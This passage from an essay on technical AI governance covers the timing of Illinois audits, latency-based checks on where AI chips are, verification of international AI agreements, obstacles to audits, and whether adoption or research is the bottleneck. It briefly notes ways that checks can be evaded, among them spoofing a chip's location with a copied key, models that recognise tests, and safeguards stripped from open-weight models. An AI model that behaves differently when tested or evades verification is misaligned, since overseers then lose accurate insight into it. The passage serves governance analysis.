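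Illinois lawmakers moved the starting date from 2027 to 2028, which leaves the public relying on developers' own accounts for another year. Missing technology can't explain all of the delay, because level 1 audits were already possible. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the duty begins. If several developers published the results of trial audits, people would know more about what the law can achieve.

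### Locating chips and checking what they compute

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips before anyone had a reliable way to track them. Reuel and colleagues write that these chips are easy to smuggle because nobody can determine a chip's location or owner after export. This has weakened the controls and makes it hard to estimate how many chips have been smuggled.

One proposed tool measures how quickly a chip replies to a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip replies within 10 milliseconds, it can be at most 1,500 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel there and back. Suppose a company buys a chip for a data centre in Singapore and secretly moves it to Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away. Its replies to a server in Singapore would then take at least 30 milliseconds, and the owner could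 only make them slower.

An owner who claims that a chip is in Singapore could still cheat the location test by copying the chip's secret key to a machine there and letting that machine answer. The test works only if nobody can copy the chip's identity, and "Open Problems in Technical AI Governance" lists identities that are hard to fake as another open problem. Inspectors could instead visit the data centre, which would take staff and permission but no new hardware, so a secure identity would help with locating chips but isn't required.

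The United States also introduced a rule about what chips compute before it had the means to check compliance. A 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but officials had no established method of finding unreported runs, so the rule depended on developers' honesty. Better tools would not have prevented President Trump from revoking the order in January 2025.

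For international agreements the order is reversed, because researchers are designing tools for treaties that no states have signed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) breaks the task into four questions:

- Did the AI models and outputs that a state declared come about in the way it claims?
- Do the declared models, data and code have the properties the agreement requires?
- Can the state account for everything its known AI data centres were doing?
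- Does anyone have hidden data centres, or large scattered collections of chips?

The report proposes six largely independent layers of verification. Some use external devices to oversee the chips. Three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence work. As with Nanda's layered safeguards, each layer helps most if it catches what the others miss. States that signed an agreement before the technical layers worked would have to rely on the three that depend on people.

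Many of these tools are at an early stage. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software, tested protected evaluations with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. The tests ran on secure areas of Nvidia H100 chips, and neither side had to reveal its secrets to the other. So far, they have covered only small systems that are not in commercial use. Developers can also use zero-knowledge proofs to show that a statement about a model is true without revealing the model. Researchers are working on such proofs for properties like fairness, but they are still too slow to compute to be practical at scale.

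Brundage and colleagues describe three obstacles to audits at levels 3 and 4. For each, they give some methods that rely on people and others that need new technology.

| Obstacle | Methods that rely on people | Methods that need new technology |
|---|---|---|
| The company may leave something out | Rewards for whistleblowers | Accounting for all computing power; proof of how a company trained each model |
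| The auditor needs information the company wants to protect | Background checks; dividing secrets among several auditors | Cryptography; AI that summarises documents and removes sensitive details |
| The findings go out of date | Auditors who work inside the company, as inspectors do at American nuclear plants | One-way data links that report continuously and can't carry commands back |

The methods in the middle column could start sooner, but they depend on the right people noticing a problem. For example, an embedded auditor might never know that an employee had carried a model out of a data centre on a USB stick. This is the best evidence for the looser reading of the premise, because an auditor without the technology can still learn a lot but cannot rule out a clever deception.

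States can sign a treaty without a way to verify compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union built up a huge secret weapons programme after signing it. States could sign a similar agreement on AI now, but any state that expected the others to cheat would have little reason to comply.

### Whether adoption is the bottleneck

The 2026 Singapore Consensus reports that many recent AI incidents were preventable with existing methods, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. Science may therefore not be the main bottleneck. The Uber crash in Section 1 was similarly a failure of management.

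The claim that more research would not be enough is credible partly because it doesn't help the researchers who contributed to the Consensus get funding.

The Consensus describes the science of preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse material as comparatively mature. The obstacles to progress there are a lack of common standards, slow adoption, and easily removed safeguards. The Consensus also names standardisation and adoption as the main barrier to watermarks and content metadata, which seems to contradict what Reuel and colleagues conclude about Article 50.

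People who disagree about whether labeling AI-generated images needs wider adoption or better technology are probably thinking of different uses. If all the large image generators attached the same kind of label, a website could sort most ordinary uploads correctly, so for that purpose adoption does seem to be the obstacle. A common label would do little against someone who removes it or who runs an open-weight model that never added one, and preventing that would take better technology.

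The claim about past incidents relies mostly on incidents that somebody noticed, which may include too many simple failures and too few subtle ones. A method that would have prevented last year's accidents may also fail against next year's models. Adopting today's methods would not solve two problems on which the Consensus itself calls for new research: models that recognise tests, and open-weight models whose safeguards people can remove.

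The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the governance paper's grid already includes writing standards, under operationalization. When Illinois has no standard to audit against, or the EU postpones a deadline until it has one, technical governance researchers could help write the missing standard. They could probably do so much sooner than engineers could develop a watermark that survives rewording.

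### Rules that create a demand for tools

People who want to legislate now can reply that tools appear because rules require them. A company has little reason to pay for an audit method that nobody has asked for. Once the law requires an annual audit, the company has to hire an audit firm, and that firm has a reason to improve its methods. The Illinois General Assembly left room for such improvement. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the law doesn't specify what those will be by 2028. From 2029, the state's emergency management agency will also publish an annual report that can recommend changes to the law. In Europe, the marking duty similarly gave people a reason to write guidelines and a code of practice.

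Governments can also create demand for audits as customers. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits before buying AI systems for fields such as health and defence. This requirement would apply only to companies that want to sell to the government, but officials could specify the level of assurance and raise it as methods improve.

However, a rule creates demand only for what is needed to comply with it. If a simple metadata label satisfies the marking duty, providers have no legal reason to develop a mark that survives tampering. The Illinois law has a similar weakness. Its maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a level 2 audit might cost $1 million or more and that levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. A developer that cared only about money would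 buy the cheapest audit the law accepts, and might even prefer to pay an occasional fine than to pay for a thorough audit.

The market may also be too small to pay for difficult research. If ten developers qualified in Illinois and each spent $1 million a year on its audit, auditors would earn $10 million a year in total. That could support a few specialist firms, but it would hardly pay for developing a new generation of secure chips.

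Demand created by a law helps most when people can develop the tool before enforcement begins. Eighteen months may be enough to agree on a standard for audit reports, but secure hardware takes years longer. A government that wants to check chip locations remotely in 2030 would therefore have to pay for the hardware's design now, before any rule requires it.
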